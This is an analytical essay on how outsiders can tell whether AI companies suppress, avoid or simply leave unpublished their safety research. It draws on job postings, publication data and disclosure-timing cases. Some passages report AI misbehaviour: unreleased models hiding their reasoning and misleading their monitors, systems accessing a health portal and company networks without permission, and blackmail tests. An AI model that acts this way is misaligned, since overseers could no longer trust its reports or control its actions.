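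Both companies publish biological and chemical test results in their system and model cards, but outsiders can't tell how much of the reports written for leadership is missing from these summaries. A copy of an OpenAI posting on chemical and biological policy lists relevant publications, beginning with the Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's plan for assessing dangerous capabilities and responding to them, and it doesn't report findings.

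A company has good reason to withhold some details that could be misused, such as which questions about weapons a model answered well. With nuclear weapons, the law may also prevent publication. Anthropic's *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)* role involves highly classified data, and the team tests models with government laboratories. But a company can often publish a conclusion, such as whether a model crossed the company's own danger threshold, without revealing the method. A missing conclusion is therefore more suspicious than missing details. The misuse argument doesn't apply to a risk such as pupils learning less, where publication wouldn't help an attacker.

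### Following a posting to publication

An outsider who wants to use a posting as evidence has to start before the result is due.

1. Archive the posting when it appears. The web address at which OpenAI advertised its biological and chemical research job later showed only a general list of 817 openings, though the investment firm Glynn Capital had a copy of the text on its own job board. Copies can disagree about whether a job is open. Glynn Capital's board listed the Research Lead job as closed, while another board marked OpenAI's *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* (2025) as live. Company records are more useful where they are public. The entry for Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) includes the date of first publication, the latest update and a requisition number, which may help to distinguish a repeated advertisement from a new vacancy.

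2. Write down the research question it names. Anthropic's nuclear posting is specific enough to follow up, since it includes measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone working in that field. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* covers emerging risks in general, so nobody could link a particular missing study to it.

3. Confirm that the company hired someone. A professional profile, a conference biography or a list of contributors may do this, and companies occasionally confirm a hire themselves, as OpenAI did with a psychiatrist. The removal of an advertisement proves little, and so does its return. One job board dated Anthropic's *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026) 13 January, and another gave 15 July as the date of last publication. Anthropic may have failed to fill the job, or it may have hired one person and wanted more. Anthropic's *Research Manager,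 Biological Safety* is better evidence that the work is under way, because it describes a team that already measures how well the safeguards perform.

4. Set a deadline before searching, and count from the hire. For tests meant for a system card, the next major model release is a sensible deadline. A trial in schools might need two years. On a two-year limit, even a researcher whom Anthropic hired for its biological safety post on 13 January 2026 would have until January 2028. It is too early to claim that longer studies begun through the 2026 postings have failed to appear.

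5. Search by topic as well as by the researcher's name, and include system cards, blog posts and policy documents. Some findings may reach officials without reaching the public. The duties in Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)* include communicating results to outsiders such as policymakers.

6. Compare the outcome with postings on uncontroversial topics at the same company. Researchers often publish less after moving to industry, so silence may be normal there whatever the subject. Suppose half of the comparison postings lead to a publication by the deadline. If three postings about a risk lead to none, that could easily be chance, since it would happen one time in eight at the same rate. Six without a publication would be much harder to dismiss, at one in 64.

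Anthropic also recruits researchers to make its models better at biology, and good results there would be welcome news. But if that team publishes more than the one studying biological weapons, the risk of misuse could explain the difference. The tutoring company's two jobs, one measuring what pupils gain from the chatbot and the other what they lose, are easier to compare because both researchers would use similar methods in similar schools and neither would produce anything dangerous.

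If the company published the gains and never the losses, lack of time would be a poor explanation. Still, the company might have avoided the study of losses rather than suppressed a finding. Managers could have stopped the work before it produced a result, and outsiders would see the same gap.

### When a company advertises no such job

Finding no job posting is weak evidence that a company never studied a risk. Suppose 40% of companies that studied the risk had advertised a job naming it, and so had 10% of companies that never studied it, perhaps because they never filled the post. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, 38% of the silent ones had a study, so we would start with a 38% chance that a given silent company had one. Finding a posting would raise that chance to 71%, but a thorough search that found none would lower it only to 29%. If just 20% of companies with a study had advertised,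 finding nothing would lower it to 35%.

Companies probably often study a risk without advertising for it. They can give the work to people they already employ. *More Applicants, Fewer Hires* reports that among customers of BambooHR, a human resources software firm, internal candidates took 62% of the roles filled in 2025, up from 51% in 2021. Companies can also recruit under a general title, such as OpenAI's frontier risk role, or pay outsiders to do the testing.

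Recruitment for the same work can also be much more visible at one company than at another. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings at xAI for work on human data, such as labelling examples used to train models, and no dedicated labelling roles at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They wrote that the other companies tend to outsource the work or keep the hiring less visible, and did not conclude that only xAI uses human labellers.

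## Publication records before and after researchers join or leave

Once an outsider has confirmed that a company hired a researcher, her publication record is evidence too. Suppose the tutoring company hires an education researcher who has been writing four papers a year on how children learn, and she then publishes nothing. The company may be withholding her results, but researchers who leave universities for companies usually publish much less, whatever they study. Her silence is therefore weak evidence until someone compares it with the usual drop.

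### The ordinary drop after a move to industry

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) measured this drop by linking the papers of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records for 2001 to 2021. Employment records show where people work even if they never publish again, whereas a list of papers can't distinguish a researcher who stopped publishing from one who left the field.

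One study compared researchers who left universities permanently for industry between 2004 and 2018 with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. Both groups had chosen to move, so the results are less likely to reflect only a difference between people who change jobs and people who don't. Three years after the move, the researchers in industry were writing about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison predicts, and they were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. They obtained 530% more patents, but from a low base, and their chance of getting one in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points.

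*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern in data on 150,000 computer scientists who had published at leading conferences. The study used online professional profiles from Revelio Labs to compare researchers who joined Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft with researchers who took tenure-track university posts. Five years later, those at the firms were publishing 57% fewer papers overall, 46% fewer on AI and 65% fewer in other areas of computer science.

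The estimates may differ partly because Akcigit and colleagues count every employer outside higher education as industry, including hospitals and banks. The six technology firms run large research laboratories, so 46% may be the better guide for someone joining a big AI developer, although neither study gives separate figures for OpenAI or Anthropic. But the 46% is uncertain, because the researchers who joined these firms had been publishing more each year before they moved. Part of the later fall is a return to normal if they did this to get recruited, but the estimate is too low if their output would have kept rising at a university.

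Both studies describe people who had moved by 2018, because each needs several years of publications after the move. Transformer reports that DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their publication rules around 2022, so an even steeper drop may be normal now.

Miserocchi and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop. Firms may keep research internal, or they may direct researchers towards subjects with commercial value. An unpublished study exists in the first case, but in the second, the risk a researcher used to work on may go unstudied. The economists suspect that the broad fall in AI papers mainly reflects research kept internal, citing the increase in patents that Akcigit and colleagues found. Patents do suggest that researchers kept working on inventions after they stopped publishing, but a finding that pupils learn less can't be patented.

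The drop also varies by subject. Among fields other than AI, Miserocchi and colleagues found some of the largest falls in human-computer interaction, where a study of how a chatbot affects its users might well appear. An outsider can therefore infer especially little when a researcher with that background stops publishing.

If companies released only their best results, their published papers should be unusually influential. The evidence is mixed. In the data on the six firms, researchers who joined became relatively more likely to produce highly cited AI papers and less likely to produce highly cited work in the rest of computer science. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, which uses a different database, finds that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry.

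### Silence from one researcher and from five

A 65% drop would reduce the education researcher's output from 4 papers a year to 1.4. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of independent events that occur at a steady average rate, her chance of publishing nothing in a given year would be e^−1.4, or about 25%.

The true figure may be higher, because papers tend to come in clusters and some people stop writing them. Akcigit and colleagues describe the 30-point fall as a reduction of one third, which implies that about 90% of researchers published something in a given year before they moved and about 60% did afterwards. About 40% therefore published nothing in a given year after moving, although many of them had probably been less productive than she was.

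Given these figures, her silence is only limited evidence of suppression. If the company suppressed all her work, an empty year would be certain, which makes it 4 times as likely as after an ordinary move (1 ÷ 0.25), or 2.5 times as likely if the 40% figure applies to her. But a company is more likely to withhold one awkward study than a researcher's entire output. If it withheld a third of her papers, her chance of an empty year would rise only from 25% to 39%, a likelihood ratio of 1.6.

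Suppose the company hired five such researchers. If each independently had a 25% chance of publishing nothing in a given year, all five would publish nothing about 0.1% of the time. With a 40% chance each, the figure would be 1%. Both figures make a year without papers look more suspicious than it is, because colleagues share a manager, a product schedule and a publication policy, so their chances of publishing are not independent. If there is a 10% chance that a policy or deadline stops the whole team from publishing, the chance that all five publish nothing is just over 10%, about a hundred times the first estimate.

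When all five researchers stop publishing, the cause is almost certainly something they have in common. It might be a lawyer who rejects any paper containing bad news, a rule that protects trade secrets, or a manager who moved all five to the next product release. In the last case, they never did the research. Outsiders can't tell from a count of missing papers which of these happened.

### Comparing topics before and after a change

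Outsiders can learn more by counting papers on each topic separately, before and after a known policy change. Tight deadlines or a blanket secrecy rule should reduce publication on most topics by similar proportions, whereas a rule against publishing bad news should mainly affect topics where research produces bad news.

Suppose the tutoring company introduced a new review for research papers. In the two years before, its researchers published ten papers on the accuracy of the tutor's answers and ten on how much pupils learn. In the two years after, they published eight on accuracy and one on learning. If the review had affected both topics equally, a split at least this lopsided against learning would occur about 5% of the time.

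That 5% is valid only for someone who chose the topic in advance. A journalist who searched ten unaffected topics for a suspicious gap would have roughly a 40% chance of finding one this large. A paper that appears soon after the change may have been approved under the old rules. The outsider should also check what universities published over the same period, because if their papers on learning fell just as steeply, researchers everywhere may have moved on to another subject.

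If a gap remains after these checks, the company may still have avoided the studies rather than withheld them, but what researchers publish after they leave can help a little in telling which. Departures are common enough for this to be useful, since about 30% of the researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues followed into industry had left industry within five years. Someone who returns to a university will probably publish more on every subject, so outsiders should look at the share of her papers on the missing topic rather than her total output.

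Suppose the education researcher wrote about learning before she joined the company, published nothing on it while she was there, and took it up again within a year of leaving. She evidently hadn't lost interest, but the company may have assigned her to other work, stopped her study, or withheld the result. Her new papers don't show which, because she normally has to leave the company's data behind. An analysis of data the company collected while she worked there would answer the existence question, if she published one.

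Researchers who leave are also unrepresentative, because people who clash with reviewers are more likely to go, and those who are content with the rules stay and say nothing. If several who left return to the same topic, an outsider learns something about the disagreement, but not how many of their former colleagues agreed with them.

### Gaps in what companies publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers from five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They also searched the titles and abstracts of the full collection for words associated with risks in everyday use, such as "hospital" and "misinformation". These topics accounted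 for only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

The table gives their counts for each topic. Each institution gets credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. The last column is calculated by division.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
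| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

The companies seem to publish unusually little on misinformation and medicine, though medical research is easier for the universities that have their own hospitals. On behaviour, which includes persuasion and excessive flattery of users, the companies published only six papers and the universities only 16, which is close to the usual ratio. None of the behavioural papers from either group covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Universities have no chatbot sales to protect, so suppression can't explain why their papers omit these topics. But they lack the companies' data on how people use the products, so the gap may have different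 causes at universities and companies.

The companies published nearly as much as the universities on accuracy, which includes hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations are embarrassing for a company too, so a general refusal to publish bad news would not produce this pattern. Companies have a commercial reason to do this research because customers want fewer errors, and papers about errors can often propose a way to reduce them.

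Some of the gaps may come from the search. The behavioural keywords included "addictive" and "persuasive" but not "loneliness" or "dependence", so a paper on emotional reliance could easily have been missed. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website. They also excluded system cards, although they acknowledge that companies discuss the risk of persuasion there. They note that their data apparently lack one of OpenAI's best-known papers, on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. The list is therefore too incomplete to establish that a company has published nothing on a subject.

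The same data show why a comparison with universities is useful. Google DeepMind's papers on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, which fits the Financial Times report of stricter rules there. But papers also fell noticeably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. DeepMind's fall was the largest, so its rules may have contributed. Strauss and colleagues also point to its shift from a research laboratory to developing the Gemini product.

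They suggest that commercial incentives may lead companies to avoid thorough studies of harm or to suppress the findings. They also argue that many company researchers are preoccupied with catastrophic risks from future AI. If so, everyday harms may be unstudied because the researchers considered those risks more important. All three explanations would lead to the same low counts.

### OpenAI's economic research

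Outsiders can apply these methods to the team in the dispute over OpenAI's economic research. The dispute began before the public complaints about suppressed results. In October 2024, Miles Brundage left OpenAI. He had led its AGI Readiness team, which worked on how prepared the company and the world were for AI with human-level abilities. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team. The team's economists moved under the company's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji.

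Brundage wrote in a farewell post that OpenAI was so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he considered important. He said some constraints on publishing are reasonable in a company, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but the constraints had become too much for him. He did not name any result that the company had stopped him from releasing.

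The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In an internal farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", WIRED reported that December. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarises the report. WIRED's sources said that at least one other member of the team had also left. DigiconAsia, a technology news site, says there were four sources and that the team had scaled back studies of which jobs are vulnerable to AI. It contrasts this with a report OpenAI released around the same time, which claimed that the company's products save business users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

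Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to Cunningham's concerns in an internal Slack message that WIRED saw. He argued that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but, as the company bringing AI into the world, also had to build solutions and not only raise problems. A spokesperson told WIRED that the economic research team does rigorous analysis, including of where AI may cause disruption.

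Job losses still feature in the team's later work, which would be surprising if managers had banned the subject. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (April 2026) sorted 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. This is close to the kind of study the team had reportedly scaled back. It appeared more than four months after WIRED's report, so the criticism may have prompted it, or the team may have planned it all along.

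A framework for classifying occupations, which concerns what may happen across the economy, is also much less awkward for OpenAI to publish than a study showing that its own customers had dismissed staff after buying ChatGPT. OpenAI is well placed to ask those customers whether they did.

OpenAI's other recent research focuses on how work is changing. In September, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) described people using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. In November, *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reported shifting demand for freelance services, along with larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Shifting demand can hurt freelancers whose services clients no longer want, but the summary gives more prominence to the growth.

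Three publications are too few to reveal a bias. Even if an impartial team led with an unwelcome result in a third of its publications on average, there would be about a 30% chance that none of three publications did so. OpenAI's website lists the April and September reports under "Global Affairs", its heading for policy matters. This fits Cunningham's complaint about advocacy, but research on jobs is relevant to policy whoever writes it, and the heading doesn't show who decided what went into the reports.

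The reassuring tone may also be accurate. The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, studied the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found no link across the American economy between jobs' exposure to AI and trends in employment or unemployment. The Russian news report *ИИ пока не изменил рынок труда США* (2026) includes the Budget Lab's caution that this doesn't rule out effects on particular occupations, companies or groups of workers. An honest economist at OpenAI could have looked for widespread job losses and found none, but she might also have found losses in a single occupation that wouldn't show up in the national figures.

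Cunningham later joined METR. Research he publishes there on AI and employment could show that he still thought the question was worth studying, though he might have chosen it for reasons unrelated to the dispute. It would not show what OpenAI's data contained unless he could use that data. Brundage's departure is even harder to use as a test, because he wanted to write about many topics and did not identify one that OpenAI had blocked.

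OpenAI employed economists to study AI's effect on jobs, and if DigiconAsia's account is right, they had at least begun work on which jobs are vulnerable. But the public accounts don't identify a finished study, with a date and a result, that the company withheld. If managers cut the work back because they expected bad news, the right term is "avoided study", and a disclosure order might turn up proposals and partial data but no paper.

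There is more evidence about the reason, but it concerns general pressure. From first-hand experience, Cunningham complained that advocacy was competing with research, and Brundage, who accepted the need for rules, described review as burdensome. Kwon's reply may have been a request for more useful research, or a reason to hold back any paper that describes a problem without a remedy, a bias that a former OpenAI policy researcher had already described. To tell which reading is right, an outsider would need to see what happened to a particular paper after Kwon or another manager asked for a solution.

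## References to unreleased studies and results admitted after outsiders found them

Companies and their staff sometimes mention unreleased studies, so outsiders don't always have to infer them from job postings and missing papers. A sales representative for the tutoring company might tell a head teacher about "our internal testing", or a former employee might mention a school trial in an interview. Companies also admit to tests after an outsider exposes a problem. The dates of those tests matter, because a test run in response to the exposure doesn't show that the company knew about the problem beforehand.

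### How much a reference pins down

A detailed reference is harder to make by mistake than a vague one, and easier to check. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of reference | Example | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Named study with a date, sample and result | "In our spring trial, pupils in forty schools did worse in unaided exams" | This study almost certainly exists |
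| Company statement about internal testing | "Internal testing shows that the tutor is safe for children" | Somebody ran some kind of test |
| Former employee's general remark | "Most of our research on children never came out" | The company has unpublished work in this area |
| Anonymous accounts | Several unnamed employees say that tests on pupils went badly | There may be bad results, but nobody outside can question the people who describe them |

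Suppose 5% of companies with an unpublished study accidentally reveal it in a reference as detailed as the first one, and 0.1% of companies without a study appear to do so because a reporter misheard or a source made it up. Such a reference is then 50 times as likely if the company has a study. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, 38% of the silent ones had a study. For a silent company with a reference this detailed, the probability of a study would be 97%.

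The chance of suppression rises only to 49%, because almost half of the unpublished studies in that example stayed inside the company for reasons unrelated to the result. Learning that the result was bad raises the chance to about 68%. It goes no higher because a study with a bad result can also go unpublished for lack of time.

These figures are accurate only if people mention suppressed studies as readily as other unpublished ones, which is doubtful. A press office will prefer to mention tests that went well, while an employee who left in anger is more likely to mention one that managers suppressed. So it helps to know who mentioned a study, though this is weak evidence of why the company didn't publish it.

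### Company statements and employees' remarks

In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased model it called Model 2, which its staff were using heavily for coding and for generating data. The company told Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

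Since Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, outsiders are unlikely to find its tests of the model in a system card. The word "evaluate" could mean anything from running a programming benchmark to trying to make the model deceive its users. The "noticeable improvement" that Anthropic reported on many internal tasks concerns the model's usefulness. To learn about a particular risk, an outsider would still have to ask whether Anthropic tested Model 2 for it, when, and what it found.

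Calvin French-Owen's remark in July 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished is poor evidence of suppression, though it sounds like an accusation when quoted alone. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives the longer passage, in which he began by saying that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" at OpenAI and mentioned the unpublished work to the company's credit. He evidently thought that at least some of it would improve OpenAI's reputation.

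French-Owen was reasonably well placed to make this claim. Willison (2025) reports in *Reflections on OpenAI* that he spent just over a year at the company while it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people, which put him in "the top 30% by tenure". Still, no one in a company that size sees every safety project, and he gives no count of studies in the quoted passage.

French-Owen's remark is most useful for estimating how likely OpenAI is to have studied a risk it has published nothing about. Suppose there is an even chance that OpenAI studied a given practical risk. If it published 70% of such studies but nothing on this risk, there would be a 23% chance that it holds an unpublished one. If it published only 30%, the chance would be 41%. The remark applies to the areas French-Owen listed, such as political bias and self-harm, and may already be out of date for some of them, since OpenAI has published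 figures on its users' mental health.

Axios published a more alarming account in November 2026, citing more than two dozen sources. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, some of the sources described internal models that concealed how they reached their answers, or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, they said, the models had been difficult or impossible to control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

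An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company's new safety requirements might delay some releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company. In the replies as the two outlets reported them, neither company confirmed or denied the tests. That should carry little weight, because companies often decline to discuss unreleased products.

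Axios's sources described what the tests found, which French-Owen did not. But the published accounts don't date the findings, name the models or give the number of trials, and they don't make clear which company each finding came from. The two dozen sources may also have been describing the same few tests. Even if every source is right, the companies may have been planning to describe the behaviour in a later system card rather than suppressing it.

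### Comparing the dates

When outsiders publish a bad result, a company often replies that it already knew about the problem. To check this, an outsider needs to know when someone at the company first knew of the company's own result and when the outside result reached the company.

A company may learn of outside findings months before they are published, because researchers often send companies their results in advance. Suppose university researchers send a tutoring company their results in March and publish them in June. The company then reveals that it ran its own trial in April. A journalist who compares April with June will conclude that the company knew first, even though it ran its trial after receiving the researchers' results.

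### IBM and the Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They were made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong about light-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but their error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% (MIT News, *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*).

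The researchers ran these tests in April and May 2017, according to Quartz's *If you're a darker-skinned woman, the best facial recognition software frequently thinks you're a man*. Buolamwini used the same set of faces in her master's thesis, also called *Gender Shades*, which she submitted that August (Buolamwini, 2017). She sent the results to all three companies on 22 December 2017, according to the project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*. The paper became public in February 2018.

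IBM replied that it had been working "for the past nine months" on a more accurate version of its service, with different training data. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that the work had taken "roughly eight to nine months" and that the new model wasn't specifically a response to the paper. Eight months before February 2018 is June 2017, so if IBM's account is accurate, IBM started the work at least six months before Buolamwini sent it her results.

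A company can start improving a product without measuring how badly it treats one group. IBM's engineers may have known that the software failed on darker-skinned women, or they may only have wanted better accuracy overall. IBM told the researchers that it had several projects on bias in its data, including bias by gender and skin type, which suggests that somebody there suspected a problem. But the only IBM measurement by skin type that Quartz reports, an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, used a set of images based on the researchers' own. IBM therefore made that measurement after the outside test, even if it had started improving the software earlier.

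On this evidence, IBM had an earlier concern but no earlier finding that outsiders can identify. Its reply that it was already fixing the problem makes it look responsible, but also raises the questions of what it knew when it began and whether it told the customers who were still using the old version.

The timing of IBM's next release gives its account some support. IBM released a new version about two months after receiving the results, while Microsoft and Megvii took about six months. An earlier start on the problem would explain the difference, but so would a faster response to the results.

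When outside researchers tested the new version of IBM's software in August 2018, they found an error rate of about 17% for darker-skinned women, roughly five times the figure IBM had given. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. A result that a company produces after an embarrassment can be accurate for the cases it counts and still make the product look much better than it is.

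Outsiders can't tell when the other two companies learned of the problem. Microsoft said it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy but didn't say when. Megvii had not replied to Buolamwini by 6 February 2018.

### Twitter's two tests of image cropping

Twitter used software to choose which part of a large photo to show in a preview. In September 2020, users began posting examples in which it seemed to favor white faces. NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020) reports that the preview of a picture of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, then the Senate majority leader, showed McConnell. Twitter said that its testing had not found "evidence of racial or gender bias" but that it had more analysis to do.

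In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (1 October 2020), Twitter said that it had tested its image-cropping system before introducing it, but that it "should've published how we did it at the same time" so that outsiders could examine the work.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and a third Twitter researcher then studied the software again and released their results in *Image Cropping on Twitter* on 18 May 2021. Reuters' *Twitter finds its AI tends to crop out Black people, men from photos* (2021) reports that, compared with choosing each group equally often, the software favoured women by 8% and white people by 4%. In *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm*, Twitter agreed that people were better than software at cropping photos, and it introduced a preview that showed users how a photo would look before they posted it.

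Twitter therefore ran two studies, one before the complaints and one after. By Twitter's account the first was reassuring, so the company had no unwelcome finding to suppress, although it did not publish the study. Only the second study produced the unwelcome result, and Twitter published it. Someone who knew only that the software was biased, and that Twitter had tested it before launch without publishing the results, might well have accused the company of a cover-up, but on the public evidence the accusation would have been wrong.

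The two results needn't contradict each other, since a small test can easily miss a difference of this size. In 200 comparisons, for example, an unbiased program would miss an even split by at least four percentage points more than a quarter of the time. The engineers could have found a slight imbalance and reasonably put it down to chance. Twitter's account is weaker, though, because it described the first result only after users had complained, when it had a strong incentive to call that result reassuring. A dated copy of the original analysis would show whether the description was accurate.

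The case also doesn't fit the disclosure models, in which a company with a reassuring finding publishes it. Twitter apparently had such a finding but didn't disclose it until users forced the company to address the subject. If companies often neglect to publish good news, an unpublished study is less likely to contain bad news than those models imply.

### OpenAI's watermarking tool

A text watermark is a pattern in an AI model's choice of words that readers don't notice but a detection program can find. It would help teachers identify essays written by ChatGPT. On 4 August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a watermarking tool, which had been ready for about a year. According to internal documents, it was 99.9% accurate when there was enough text to examine.

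OpenAI then added an account of the work to a blog post from that May. It confirmed that it had developed the watermarking method and said it was highly accurate even when someone had paraphrased parts of the text. But it said people could defeat the watermark by running the text through a translation program or another AI model. It was also worried about stigmatising non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write in English.

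In this case OpenAI's work clearly came before the outside report, and attentive outsiders had known about it for more than a year and a half. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working at OpenAI, said in a public lecture in November 2022 that the company had a working prototype. He named the engineer who had built it and estimated that a few hundred words or parts of words were enough for detection. These details left little doubt that the work existed, but they couldn't explain why OpenAI did not go on to release the tool.

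The Journal reported that in an April 2023 OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a competitor's product didn't. OpenAI therefore had a commercial motive for withholding the tool, as well as the technical and social reasons it gave. All of these may have contributed, and the survey doesn't show which was decisive.

OpenAI may have kept the accuracy figure private because teachers would ask why it wasn't using the watermark, which would make the figure a suppressed finding. Or it may not have published the figure because it was still trying to make the watermark harder to remove. To tell which, an outsider would need the messages in which managers discussed whether to release the tool.

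### Two incidents in 2026

Outsiders can compare dates in the same way when a company may have kept quiet about an event rather than a study. In June 2026, an OpenAI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

Between June and its discovery of the incident in August, OpenAI had no knowledge to withhold, even if it had unread logs. It then knew for 10 to 40 days before telling the government, depending on the day in August it made the discovery. Investigators could easily need two weeks to establish what had happened, but nearly six would be harder to explain, so the exact date would affect how outsiders judge the delay.

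Google confirmed in September 2026 that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. Outsiders don't know when Google learned of this. If its staff noticed at the time, the company withheld the information for about four months. If they discovered it in September while searching old records, the delay was a few weeks at most. Both versions fit the public dates, so outsiders can't yet say that Google concealed anything.

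Neither disclosure shows that the company had studied the underlying risk. A company can know that one of its models entered a system it shouldn't have without knowing how often this happens. An outsider who wants to know whether OpenAI or Google has measured the frequency should ask separately.

### Whether companies will stop mentioning internal work

Companies may stop mentioning their internal tests if outsiders use every mention against them. Fortune raised a similar worry in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, published in May 2025 after Anthropic reported the blackmail tests on Claude Opus 4. Critics attacked Anthropic on social media, and some said the results made them distrust it. Fortune thought other companies would probably respond by disclosing less.

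Its examples don't show companies disclosing less in response to the criticism of Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a "frontier" model, and Google published a thin report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing it, but those lapses date from April and March 2025, before the criticism. Anthropic itself went on publishing unflattering results, including the 2026 experiment in which Claude models mislabelled transcripts. However, Anthropic sees an advantage in discussing dangerous AI, so it isn't a good guide to other companies, and a company that had decided to say less probably wouldn't announce it.

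The worry is reasonable even without a clear example. If outsiders treated any reference to an unpublished study as proof of suppression, a company whose school trial collapsed because too many schools dropped out would be worse off for mentioning it than a competitor that had never run one. Its lawyers would tell staff to stop talking about research, and managers might question whether the next trial was worth the trouble. Outsiders would lose a source of evidence, and some risks would go unstudied.

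Outsiders can avoid much of this harm by concluding only what the reference supports. If a company mentions a school trial, they can reasonably ask for its date, size and result, and why the company didn't publish it, but the mention alone doesn't justify an accusation. They should also ask competitors that have mentioned nothing whether they ever tested for the same problem, so that companies can't avoid questions by staying silent.

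Companies also have reasons to keep mentioning their tests. When users accused Twitter of bias, its obvious defence was that it had tested for bias, but using that defence meant revealing that an unpublished test existed. A tutoring company that wants to reassure parents is in the same position. Companies also can't fully control what their researchers say in lectures or what former employees write, although contracts can make both groups more cautious.

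Companies are most likely to stop making the references they volunteer, such as Twitter's acknowledgement that it should have published its method. Twitter could have left that out of its answer to users. If critics had treated the acknowledgement as a confession that Twitter knew about the bias, they would have misread the evidence and given other companies' lawyers a good argument for leaving such statements out.

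## Closed teams and dismissed researchers

Companies close research teams for many reasons, most of which involve no unwelcome result. But when a closure is sudden, outsiders often suspect that the team found something. Suppose the tutoring company closes its team of five education researchers without warning. If their trial had gone badly, the company would have had a motive to split up the people who knew the result.

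Closing a team is also a poor way to keep a result secret, because it may leave five people who know it looking for work elsewhere, some of them with a grievance. A company that wanted to withhold a trial's findings could reject the paper and reassign the researchers.

Outsiders can infer less from a team's sudden closure than they might think, because managers often keep a reorganisation confidential until they announce it. A closure that looks abrupt may follow months of discussion.

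### Other explanations for a closure

Different events are likely to follow under each explanation, so an outsider can learn more by waiting a year or two than by judging the closure on the day it happens.

| Explanation | What outsiders would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Suppressed finding | A nearly finished study never appears, while comparable work continues |
| Reorganisation | The same people publish on the same subject from other teams |
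| Cost | The company cuts other teams at about the same time |
| Loss of a leader | The closure follows a resignation, and some of the staff leave too |
| Finished task | The team publishes a final report or hands over a tool to product staff |
| Decision to stop studying the subject | Papers on earlier work appear for a while, then nothing |

A company that stops studying a risk can do lasting harm even if it has hidden nothing. If the tutoring company publishes everything it knows about this year's chatbot but then spends the research budget on a voice feature, next year's chatbot will carry a risk that the company hasn't studied.

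A closure alone should change the odds only slightly. Suppose all 806 silent companies in the earlier example had a team for the subject, and each year 15% of those with a suppressed finding close the team, compared with 10% of the others. Learning that a company had closed its team would then raise its chance of suppression from 19% to 26%.

### Superalignment

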